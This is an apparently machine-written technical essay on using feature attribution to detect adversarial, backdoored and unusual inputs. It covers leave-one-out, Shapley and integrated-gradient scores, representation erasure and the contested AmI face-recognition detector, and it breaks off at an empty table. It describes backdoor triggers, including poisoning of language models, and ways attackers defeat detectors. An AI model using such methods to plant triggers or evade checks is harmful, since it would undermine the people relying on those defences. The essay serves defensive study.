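# Detecting anomalous inputs to neural networks with feature attribution

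## Anomalous inputs, feature attribution and how a detector is scored

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution. They were first developed to help people understand and debug models. Since about 2018, researchers have also used the scores to detect inputs that someone has tampered with. A detector of this kind computes the scores for an incoming input, compares them with the scores for normal inputs, and flags the input if they differ too much.

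Much of the work concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x as input and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes image classifiers this way, with pixel values as the input and the class with the highest probability as the label. The classifier computes the probabilities through layers of arithmetic, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights in those layers to bring the outputs as close as it can to the known labels of a training set. The user then checks the classifier's accuracy on examples held out of training. High accuracy on these examples is evidence only about how the classifier handles inputs of the same sort.

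### Three kinds of anomalous input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a network mislabel an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, though the network names the right animal for one and the wrong animal for the other.

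Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the weighted sums that a network computes over thousands of inputs. Suppose the weights on n inputs have average size m. Raising each input with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lowering each input with a negative weight by the same amount, raises the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays small. In one demonstration, changes about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. Another network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered by much larger amounts, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding adversarial examples to its training cut the error to 17.9%, still far above the error of around 1% that such networks made on unaltered digits.

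A poisoned input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or phrase that activates a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in the model during training and that appears only when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary signs, so a buyer who tested it on held-out images would have found nothing wrong. Adversarial examples, by contrast, exploit flaws in an honestly trained model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studies backdoors in language models. It considers an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples and wants the model to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, and it notes that the usual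 evaluations can miss such a backdoor.

The third kind is an input that is unlike the training data, which can happen without an attacker. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. It relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The 94% accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an essay from a website that contains no such words. This third kind is a problem for a detector because a harmless but unusual input can set off the same alarm as an attack.

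### Scoring the parts of an input

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature, relative to a reference input that represents the absence of every feature. The reference is necessary because crediting a feature with an effect means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that feature. Influence functions, by contrast, score training examples.

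The most direct way to make the comparison is to take the feature out. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published methods all do this in some form, and that three choices fix each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to boil the results down to a score. The leave-one-out score makes the simplest choice at the last step. For feature i,

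φᵢ = f(x)_c − f(x with feature i masked)_c

where c is the class that the model predicts for the intact input and f(x)_c is the probability it gives to that class. A positive score means that the feature supported the prediction. A negative score means that the model would have been more confident without it.

For example, a classifier of film reviews might label the intact sentence "The film was dreadful" negative, with probability 0.94 (an invented figure).

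| Word masked | Probability of "negative" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| film | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| was | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| dreadful | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Nearly all of the prediction rests on one word, as a reader would expect.

The missing word has to be replaced with something, and the choice of this reference value affects the score. For text it may be a special mask token. For images, Covert and colleagues list zeros, grey pixels, blurring and patches drawn from a generative model. None of these is neutral in every case. Blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains in the picture. A grey square may lower the probability just because the network has never seen anything like it in training, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues note for altered images in general. The score then measures how unusual the replacement is as well as how important the original content was.

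The other weakness is redundancy. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual interpretation of the score for a token (a word or word fragment), which is that the token has no influence if removing it leaves the probability unchanged. But suppose a model reading "Dull plot, dreadful acting" gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 when both "dull" and "dreadful" are present, 0.90 when only one is, and 0.50 when neither is. Removing either word alone lowers the probability by only 0.05, so both look unimportant, although together they raised it by 0.45.

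Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, recommend the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that takes a weighted average of a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features. In the example, each word adds 0.40 on its own and 0.05 when the other is already present, so each gets the average, 0.225, and together they account for the whole 0.45. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice people estimate the value from samples. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of one input with random parts missing and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

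Leave-one-out scoring takes less computation, but it still needs one run of the model per feature and one for the intact input, or 10,001 runs to score every pixel of a 100-by-100 image. Gradients take even less. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature moves a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network, a computation also used in training, gives the gradients for all features. But a gradient can miss a feature's effect when the output has already levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. With a reference of 0 and an input of 2, x alone has raised the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero.

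Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output under study, normally f(x)_c, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the features sum to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, the integral is approximated with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The usual reference is a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation.

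The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from four different sets of axioms. Attribution methods can disagree even on simple functions. For min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Because the pattern a detector uses depends partly on the attribution method, an input that stands out under one method may look ordinary under another.

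### How tampering can show up in the scores

All of the detectors rest on the conjecture that a tampered input may get the attacker's chosen label through different features from those that normally produce it, or through features that conflict with each other. If so, the pattern of attribution scores can reveal the tampering. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), shows a picture of a sandal that an attacker has altered so that a classifier labels it a shirt. The altered picture's map of attribution scores does not resemble that of a real shirt. For the stop sign, the scores would ideally be concentrated on the Post-it note. In an adversarial image, the original object is still there, and parts of it may score against the false label.

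None of this is guaranteed, because an attack may work through much the same features as a normal input, and normal inputs differ a good deal among themselves. Experiments are needed for each model and attack to show whether the two sets of patterns separate.

There are two ways to build a detector from attribution scores. A supervised detector is a second classifier, trained on the labelled scores of normal inputs and known attacks. X-Ensemble, one such system in the survey, trains several networks, each on the scores from a different attribution method, and combines their outputs. Supervised training makes good use of regularities in the known attacks, but the detector may learn little else. Liu and colleagues object that adversarial training tends to overfit to the method that generated its examples, and the same objection applies to detectors trained on examples of attacks.

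An unsupervised detector is built using only normal inputs. Its builder reduces each input's attribution scores to a single number, such as a measure of their spread, computes that number for a thousand normal inputs, and sets a threshold that 5% of them exceed. The detector then flags any input above the threshold as anomalous. Setting the threshold requires no assumption about the attack, though the choice of number usually reflects some guess about what attacks look like. The share of normal inputs flagged will also drift from 5% if the normal inputs change after deployment.

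A detector's performance depends as much on what the attacker knows as on how the detector was trained. The security literature calls an attacker white-box if they know everything about the model, including its weights, and black-box if they see only its outputs. Black-box attackers are still dangerous because they can build a substitute model, and adversarial examples that fool the substitute often fool the original. An informed attacker also knows about the detector and tries to defeat it together with the model. This is a particularly serious concern for attribution, because the scores are a function of the input and an attacker can try to steer them. Liu and colleagues cite work in which attackers controlled both the prediction and its explanation with changes that people could not see. Attackers who don't know about the detector are an easier test, so a detection rate measured only against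 them may not predict well how the detector would perform against informed attackers.

### Error rates and base rates

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of anomalous inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Suppose three anomalous inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The anomalous input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

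The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common anomalous inputs are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalous inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of normal ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of its flags would be correct. Attacks on a working system are likely to be much rarer. If 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous, then 100,000 inputs include 100 anomalous ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, or 4,995. Fewer than 2% of the 5,090 flagged inputs are therefore anomalous, and somebody who checks them all by hand will go through more than fifty false alarms for each real attack.

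Catching every attack would hardly change this, because only 100 out of 5,095 flags would be correct, which is still under 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help far more. There would then be about 100 false alarms and 95 detected attacks, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. The AUC is a poor guide to performance at such a low false positive rate because it averages over all thresholds, including many that are impractical. Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

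## Representation erasure in text classifiers

Leave-one-out scoring of text has a forerunner in an image method called occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether a classifier that labels an image correctly has located the object or is relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label, so the classifier had evidently located the dog. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel changed the output most. The features that respond most strongly to an image can therefore differ from the ones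 that most affect the network's decision.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same idea to text and to the inside of the network. They erased input words, single dimensions of word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words in a network) and hidden units (the values a network computes between input and output). They wanted to explain decisions and find the causes of errors, and did not test tampered inputs. But detectors that delete words or cover pixels rely on the same measurement, so they share its weaknesses.

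### The importance score

Take a labelled example e with correct label c, and let S(e, c) = −log P(c), where P(c) is the probability that the model gives to c. S is zero when the model is certain of the correct label and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Let S(e, c, ¬d) be the same quantity after the erasure of d, which can be a vector dimension or a word. Li and colleagues define the importance of d as the relative change in S, averaged over a set of examples E. As printed, their formula subtracts the value after erasure from the value before it, so a word that supports the correct label would get a negative score. The paper's tables have the opposite sign. The version that fits them is

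I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ [S(e, c, ¬d) − S(e, c)] / S(e, c)

where the sum runs over the examples in E. The paper also calls S the log-likelihood, which would mean dropping the minus sign from its definition. That wouldn't fix the discrepancy, because the minus signs cancel in the ratio.

Each term in the sum equals S(e, c, ¬d)/S(e, c) − 1. The ratio can't be negative, so no score can fall below −1, and a term reaches −1 only if the erasure makes the model certain of the correct label. There is no upper limit, because S(e, c) in the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. Three invented cases show how this differs from the plain leave-one-out score:

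| Probability of correct label before erasure | After erasure | Leave-one-out score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 104 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

After the first erasure, the model still assigns 90% probability to the correct label, yet this erasure scores almost fifty times as high as the second, which probably changes the label. The highest score in the paper, 104 for "masterpiece", is an average of such ratios, and a few sentences with nearly certain predictions could account for most of it. A detector that thresholded this score would respond mainly to the model's confidence before the erasure. It would also need the correct label, which is unavailable for an incoming input. The leave-one-out score avoids both problems by using the plain change in the predicted label's probability.

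### Word vectors and hidden units

To study individual vector dimensions, Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight tasks, including tagging parts of speech, recognising names and predicting how often a word occurs. The inputs were 50-dimensional word vectors from word2vec or GloVe, two widely used methods for producing them. After training, they set one dimension at a time to zero and computed its importance. With word2vec, the networks relied on some dimensions more than others, and some tasks shared important dimensions.

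With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. Importance spread across most of the remaining dimensions only after they had removed both. Accuracy hardly changed. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, went from 91.2% with all dimensions to 91.5% without dimension 31 and 91.4% without either. The exception was word-frequency prediction, where the mean squared error rose from 0.349 to 0.413 with both removed. This fits their explanation that the two dimensions mostly encode how common a word is. The size of a word's value in dimension 31 accounts for 55% of the variation in frequency across words, and the size of its value in dimension 26 accounts for 27%.

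A high importance score therefore shows that a particular trained network depends on a dimension, but a retrained network may find the same information elsewhere. A detector monitors one trained network, so the scores computed without retraining are the right ones for it. If the network's owner retrains it, the scores of normal inputs may shift even if accuracy stays the same, and the owner would then have to reset the detector's threshold.

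The results for hidden units support the same conclusion. Importance was concentrated in a few dimensions at the input and spread more evenly across units in higher layers, where scores were also generally lower. In these networks, erasing a single unit near the output had little effect because other units carried much the same information.

### Sentiment words

The word-level experiments used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews, each with one of five labels from very negative to very positive. Li and colleagues compared a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, with an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network retains, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. The models labeled 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% of sentences correctly, respectively.

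In all three models, the highest-scoring words were ones that express an opinion. "Masterpiece" scored 3.3 in the simple network, 32 in the LSTM and 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, and "disaster" scored 0.02, 3.4 and 3.7. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates make LSTMs better at focusing on sentiment words. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the relative score also inflates the figures for more confident models. Reporting the plain change in probability as well would have helped separate the two explanations.

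Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. The lowest score in the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". "Skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is praise, and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Li and colleagues sorted such cases into four patterns. A word may describe the film's content instead of its quality, take on the opposite of its usual meaning, appear in an ironic or hypothetical remark ("i should be enjoying this"), or belong to a concession that the rest of the sentence outweighs.

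These errors resemble an attack in that one word pushes the model towards a wrong label. If the model classified the "skip" sentence as negative, "skip" would have a high leave-one-out score for that label, as a trigger word would. A detector that flagged any input whose label depended on one word would therefore flag some honest reviews, including many short ones that the model had classified correctly.

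### The fewest words that change a decision

Single-word scores say little about phrases. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label:

minimise |D| subject to L(e − D) ≠ L(e)

The smallest set of words whose removal changes the label can't be found by trying every subset, because a review of 120 words has 2¹²⁰ of them, or more than 10³⁶. Li and colleagues instead kept the classifier fixed and trained a second model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and learns from a reward. For each word, the second model takes the classifier's internal representation of the word and outputs a probability of removing it. Words are then removed at random according to those probabilities, and the classifier labels what is left. If the label has changed, the reward is 1 divided by the number of words removed; otherwise it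 is 0. Changing the label by removing two words therefore gives a reward of 0.5, and removing ten gives 0.1. A penalty for switching between keeping and removing words within a sentence encourages the model to keep or remove whole phrases.

They tested the method on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, where guests had rated aspects such as value, rooms, service and location from 1 to 5. For each of these four aspects, they picked the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the others, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by judging the overall tone. They searched for minimal sets in two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to give some words and sentences more weight than others.

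The published results are four reviews with the removed words marked. The method mostly picked out phrases about the aspect in question, though for the LSTM it had to remove more words and sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. Four examples are too few to show how reliably the method finds sensible phrases. Li and colleagues don't report how often the search succeeded or how many words it removed on average, and they don't compare it with a simpler search. The classifiers were also weak. The LSTM predicted the rating for rooms correctly in 29.8% of cases and the memory network in 39.4%, compared with 41.1% for a simple classifier based on pairs of adjacent words.

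Minimal erasure could still be useful for detection because it uses the predicted label and doesn't require the correct one. If removing two words from a long document reverses its classification, those words are worth inspecting. The difficulty is the computation needed to search for the smallest set of words, a search that single-word deletion avoids.

### When either word is enough

Deleting one word at a time fails when words are redundant. Partly redundant words, such as "dull" and "dreadful", lower each other's scores, and fully redundant words score zero. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for a label if a text contains word A, word B or both, and 0 otherwise. When both words are present, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, although the label depends entirely on these two words.

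Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe this failure and prove that leave-one-out scores almost never equal Shapley values. Their proof uses the following form of the Shapley value for word i in a text of n words:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

R runs over all n! orders in which the words could be added to an empty text, P is the set of words that come before i in that order, and v is the model's output when only those words are present, minus its output for the empty text. The leave-one-out score is the term in brackets when i comes last, which happens in 1/n of the orders. The Shapley value also counts the other orders. In one of the example's two orders, A comes first and raises the output from 0 to 1, and B then adds nothing. In the other order, the roles are reversed. The Shapley value of each word is therefore the average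 of 1 and 0, which is ½.

An input can therefore carry two cues, each strong enough to produce the attacker's label, and get a low leave-one-out score for both. A detector that looks for one dominant feature would miss this input. Flat scores are not a reason to suspect an input either, because normal text is also redundant. A critic who hates a film, for example, tends to say so more than once. The problem affects any detector built on leave-one-out scores, including ML-LOO, which applies them to images.

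Deleting words in pairs would reveal A and B, but a 120-word text has 7,140 pairs, and the test would still miss three redundant cues. Finding those would require deleting words in triples, of which there are 280,840. Shapley values would detect the three cues but give each only a third of the credit, and if a cue had ten copies, each would get a tenth. For long texts, Shapley values have to be estimated from samples, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the error bounds can be quite loose.

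*MinShap* (2026) also criticizes Shapley values, pointing out that a feature can get a positive value even if it adds nothing once all the others are known. This is a flaw when the goal is to discard surplus features, but it helps a detector, because a duplicated cue adds nothing once its copy is known and can still get a positive value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a more worrying objection. It proves that for some logical functions, a feature relevant to the output gets a Shapley value of exactly zero while an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value. These functions are artificial, and the proof doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

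A remedy that takes less computation is to recompute the scores after each deletion. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" gets the highest score and is masked, "liked" still reveals the sentiment, and a second round of scoring can identify "liked" as important. But in the pure either-or case, A and B both score zero at the start, so the procedure has no reason to delete either one first.

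### Erased inputs that resemble no training example

A gap in a sentence can affect a model simply because it is unfamiliar, as a grey square in a photograph can. For example, one item in the sentiment dataset used by Li and colleagues is the single word "brimful", followed by a full stop and labelled neutral. Erasing the word improved the simple recurrent network's answer, giving a score of −0.86. The word may have misled the network, but the network may also label an almost empty input neutral.

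Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the average colour. A classifier that had scored 76.68% on intact images got 0.5% of the altered ones right. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way got 63.53% right. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first classifier failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

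Removing one word from a sentence changes the input far less than removing 90% of an image, so unfamiliar inputs should distort leave-one-out scores much less. Shapley values and LIME, the standard remedy for redundancy, are more affected because they run the model on inputs with many parts missing.

A detector can tolerate some of the distortion, because the scores of tampered and normal inputs may still differ if erasure disturbs the model equally in both. But the disturbance also varies among normal inputs. For example, it is likely to be larger in a six-word sentence than in a long document. This variation raises the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 5%, so the detector misses more attacks.

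Hooker and colleagues introduced a test of attribution methods called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new classifier, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random removal. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. This result may not count against detectors that use these methods, because ROAR has flaws. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring the attribution maps improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model. With blurred maps, ROAR removes pixels in solid patches, which destroys more of the image than removing the same number of scattered pixels. ROAR also evaluates a method by the performance of a new classifier, while a detector needs scores that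 are accurate for the original classifier.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Given a passage on Nikola Tesla, one model gave the same answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and to the single word "did", with confidence of 0.78 for the full question and 0.91 for the single word. On three tasks, inputs often shrank to one or two words with little loss of confidence. People who saw the shortened questions in the reading task scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for the full questions. The importance scores of the remaining words also changed sharply between deletions. In one question, deleting a supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest.

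Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the models, which never learned to be uncertain about nonsensical inputs. Whatever the cause, if a model stays confident when it sees only fragments, deleting an important word may not lower its confidence, and the word will look harmless to a detector. They partly fixed this by training the models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the average shortened question in the reading task grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, but the models still needed much less of the question than a person would.

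A more direct remedy is to train the model on erased inputs. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of the examples used for fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Across 16 datasets, scores based on masking became consistently better at identifying the words the model relied on. A company could do this before adding a detector, but only if it trains the classifier itself rather than using a finished model.

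Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using a visual cue after its removal. This is not a third objection to erasing parts of the input, because the removal that fails takes place inside the network. Wang and Lu ran a classifier on pairs of images, one with a cue such as a watery background behind a bird and one without it. They kept only the pairs in which removing the cue from the image lowered the predicted class's score, so erasure at the input had an effect in every case. Then, layer by layer, they replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the image without it. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, it stopped doing so at some later point, typically about 60% of the way through the network, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

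The finding matches how importance spread out over the higher layers of Li and colleagues' networks. A detector that erases hidden values at the location of a suspicious patch in a late layer could get a score near zero even if the patch determined the label. Erasing the patch in the input or the first few layers avoids this error.

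## AmI, a detector for face recognition, and the dispute over it

Erasing a hidden unit shows how much a network depends on it but not what it represents. AmI, a detector of adversarial examples for face recognition, relies on knowing what some units represent. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea behind AmI with a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher. After a barely noticeable change to the photograph, a face recognition network identified her as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth looked the same, so the network had presumably relied on something else. Tao and colleagues conjectured that networks recognise ordinary faces mainly by features that people can see, while adversarial examples work through features that people can't.

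AmI therefore runs each image through both the original network and a copy that gives more weight to neurons (hidden units) associated with visible features. If the two networks identify the face as different people, AmI flags the image.

### Finding the witness neurons

Tao and colleagues chose four attributes: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. Software outlined the parts of each face, and people labelled the outlines. To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues took a base photograph, replaced its nose with other people's noses, and measured how much the value f_j of each neuron j changed:

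Δ_sub(j) = |f_j(base) − f_j(base with another nose)|

They kept the neurons that changed by more than the median for their layer. Some of these would also respond to many other changes in the face, so Tao and colleagues added a check in the opposite direction. They pasted the base photograph's nose onto other people's faces and measured the change again:

Δ_pres(j) = |f_j(base) − f_j(another face with the base nose)|

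A neuron that represents the nose should hardly change here, because the nose is the one thing that has stayed the same. The neurons whose change was at or below the median passed this check. Those that passed both are the witness neurons for the nose:

W_nose = {j : Δ_sub(j) > median} ∩ {j : Δ_pres(j) ≤ median}

Tao and colleagues repeated this with ten base photographs and settled disagreements by majority vote.

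They used real noses because covering the nose with a black or white rectangle didn't work well. They say a rectangle reveals which neurons respond to the presence of a nose, whereas recognising a person depends on which nose it is.

The procedure found fewer than 20 witnesses per attribute in each layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons. If the two checks were unrelated, roughly a quarter of the neurons in a layer would pass both. The much smaller number suggests most neurons that respond strongly when the nose changes also respond strongly when the nose stays the same and the rest of the face changes.

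Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge from the witnesses' values whether an attribute, such as a nose, was present in an image. On faces from the VGG Face dataset, it was right 93.5% to 99% of the time, compared with 83% to 95.5% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons of a late layer. This shows that the witnesses carry information about the attributes, but not that they distinguish one nose from another, as AmI requires by Tao and colleagues' own argument.

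### The second network

The second network has the same weights as the original, and AmI adjusts its neurons' values layer by layer as it processes an image. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' values in a layer. If a non-witness neuron has a value v above μ, AmI reduces it to

v′ = v × e^(−(v − μ)/(ασ))

and it increases the value of each witness to

v′ = v × [ε + 1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))]

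where min is apparently the lowest witness value in the layer. Tao and colleagues set α to 100, β to 60 and ε to 1.15, and report that they chose β and ε using 100 ordinary photographs.

The dispute centred on the choice of β. AmI multiplies a witness three standard deviations above the minimum by about 1.20 when β is 60 and by about 1.60 when β is 5. Because AmI repeats this adjustment in successive layers, a smaller β can make the second network differ much more from the original.

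In pooling layers, which shrink an image's internal representation, AmI also crops the edges from the non-witness neurons' outputs and stretches what remains back to the original size. In one layer, for example, it cuts a 28-by-28 grid to 24 by 24 before enlarging it. Tao and colleagues count this as part of the weakening.

### Results against seven attacks

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network, with 100 adversarial examples for each of seven attacks. Two attacks added a visible patch or pair of glasses to the face. Three were versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen label. The other two, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM), were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success. FGSM changes the image in a single step, and BIM takes many smaller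 steps.

AmI detected 94% of the adversarial examples on average. Its detection rate was lowest for the glasses, at 85%, and ranged from 91% to 100% for the Carlini–Wagner attacks. It also flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs and 8.97% of 1,000 photographs from a separate collection of celebrity faces. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that compares a network's outputs for an image and a simplified version of it, detected 55% of the adversarial examples and flagged 23.32% of ordinary photographs.

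AmI clearly did better than feature squeezing in this experiment, but a false positive rate near 10% would be hard to accept in practice. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than one in a hundred of AmI's flags would be correct. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that systems built on a network called FaceNet accept 99.27% of genuine pairs of photographs, so they turn away fewer than 1% of honest users. Adding AmI could raise the share turned away more than tenfold.

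Tao and colleagues also tested parts of AmI separately. The false positive rate rose to 20.41% without the preservation check and to 30.61% without the substitution check, so requiring both reduces false alarms. Weakening alone detected an average of 89% of the attacks. Strengthening alone detected an average of 58%, and no more than 19% of the patch and glasses attacks. Most of AmI's success therefore seems to come from its changes to the non-witness neurons, and some of it may have little to do with human-readable features. The weakening formula reduces a non-witness value three standard deviations above μ by only about 3%, so the cropping may account for much of the detection. Tao and colleagues don't report a test of the cropping alone.

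They then left out the witnesses for one attribute at a time. Detection usually fell by less than five percentage points, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the false positive rate rose to between 18% and 27%, so AmI depends more on the choice of attributes than the detection rates suggest.

Three reviewers assessed the paper for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. One asked how the method would extend to tasks without obvious attributes, and another pointed out that eyeglasses and beards overlap other parts of the face. In the published reviews, none of them asked for a test against an informed attacker.

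### Carlini's result and the effect of β

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reported that untargeted attacks not designed against AmI reduced its detection rate to 0%. He also objected that Tao and colleagues gave no threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and how much they may change the image. Without one, it is hard to say what their 94% was meant to guarantee.

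In October 2023, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* tried to reproduce both papers and criticised both. It reported that AmI's performance depended heavily on its hyperparameters (settings such as β that the builder chooses), and that AmI could still detect Carlini's attack under a different setting. Qian Ma, who had posted the paper, withdrew it nine days later. Ma and Ye (2025) made much the same argument, with detailed figures, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They tested AmI and, despite the title, did not propose a new detector.

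Ma and Ye used the published code and data but could not reproduce the original detection rates with β set to 60. They then adjusted β separately for each attack until the rates matched. The patch and glasses attacks each appear twice because Tao and colleagues tested two target labels.

| Attack | Rate reported by Tao and colleagues | Ma and Ye's rate at β = 60 | β that matched the reported rate |
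|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye infer that Tao and colleagues obtained their high rates by adjusting β without saying so. This is possible, but matching the rates is weak evidence for it, because if the detection rate changes steadily with β, some value of β will reproduce almost any rate. A difference in software could also explain why the default setting performed worse. Still, if AmI needs a different β for each attack, its operator has to know which attack to expect, and Tao and colleagues designed AmI to work without that knowledge. Ma and Ye also don't report how many ordinary photographs AmI would flag at the settings in the table.

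They do give such figures for the attack in Carlini's published code. They used the code to generate 6,705 altered images and ran AmI with β at 60 and at 5:

| Outcome | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
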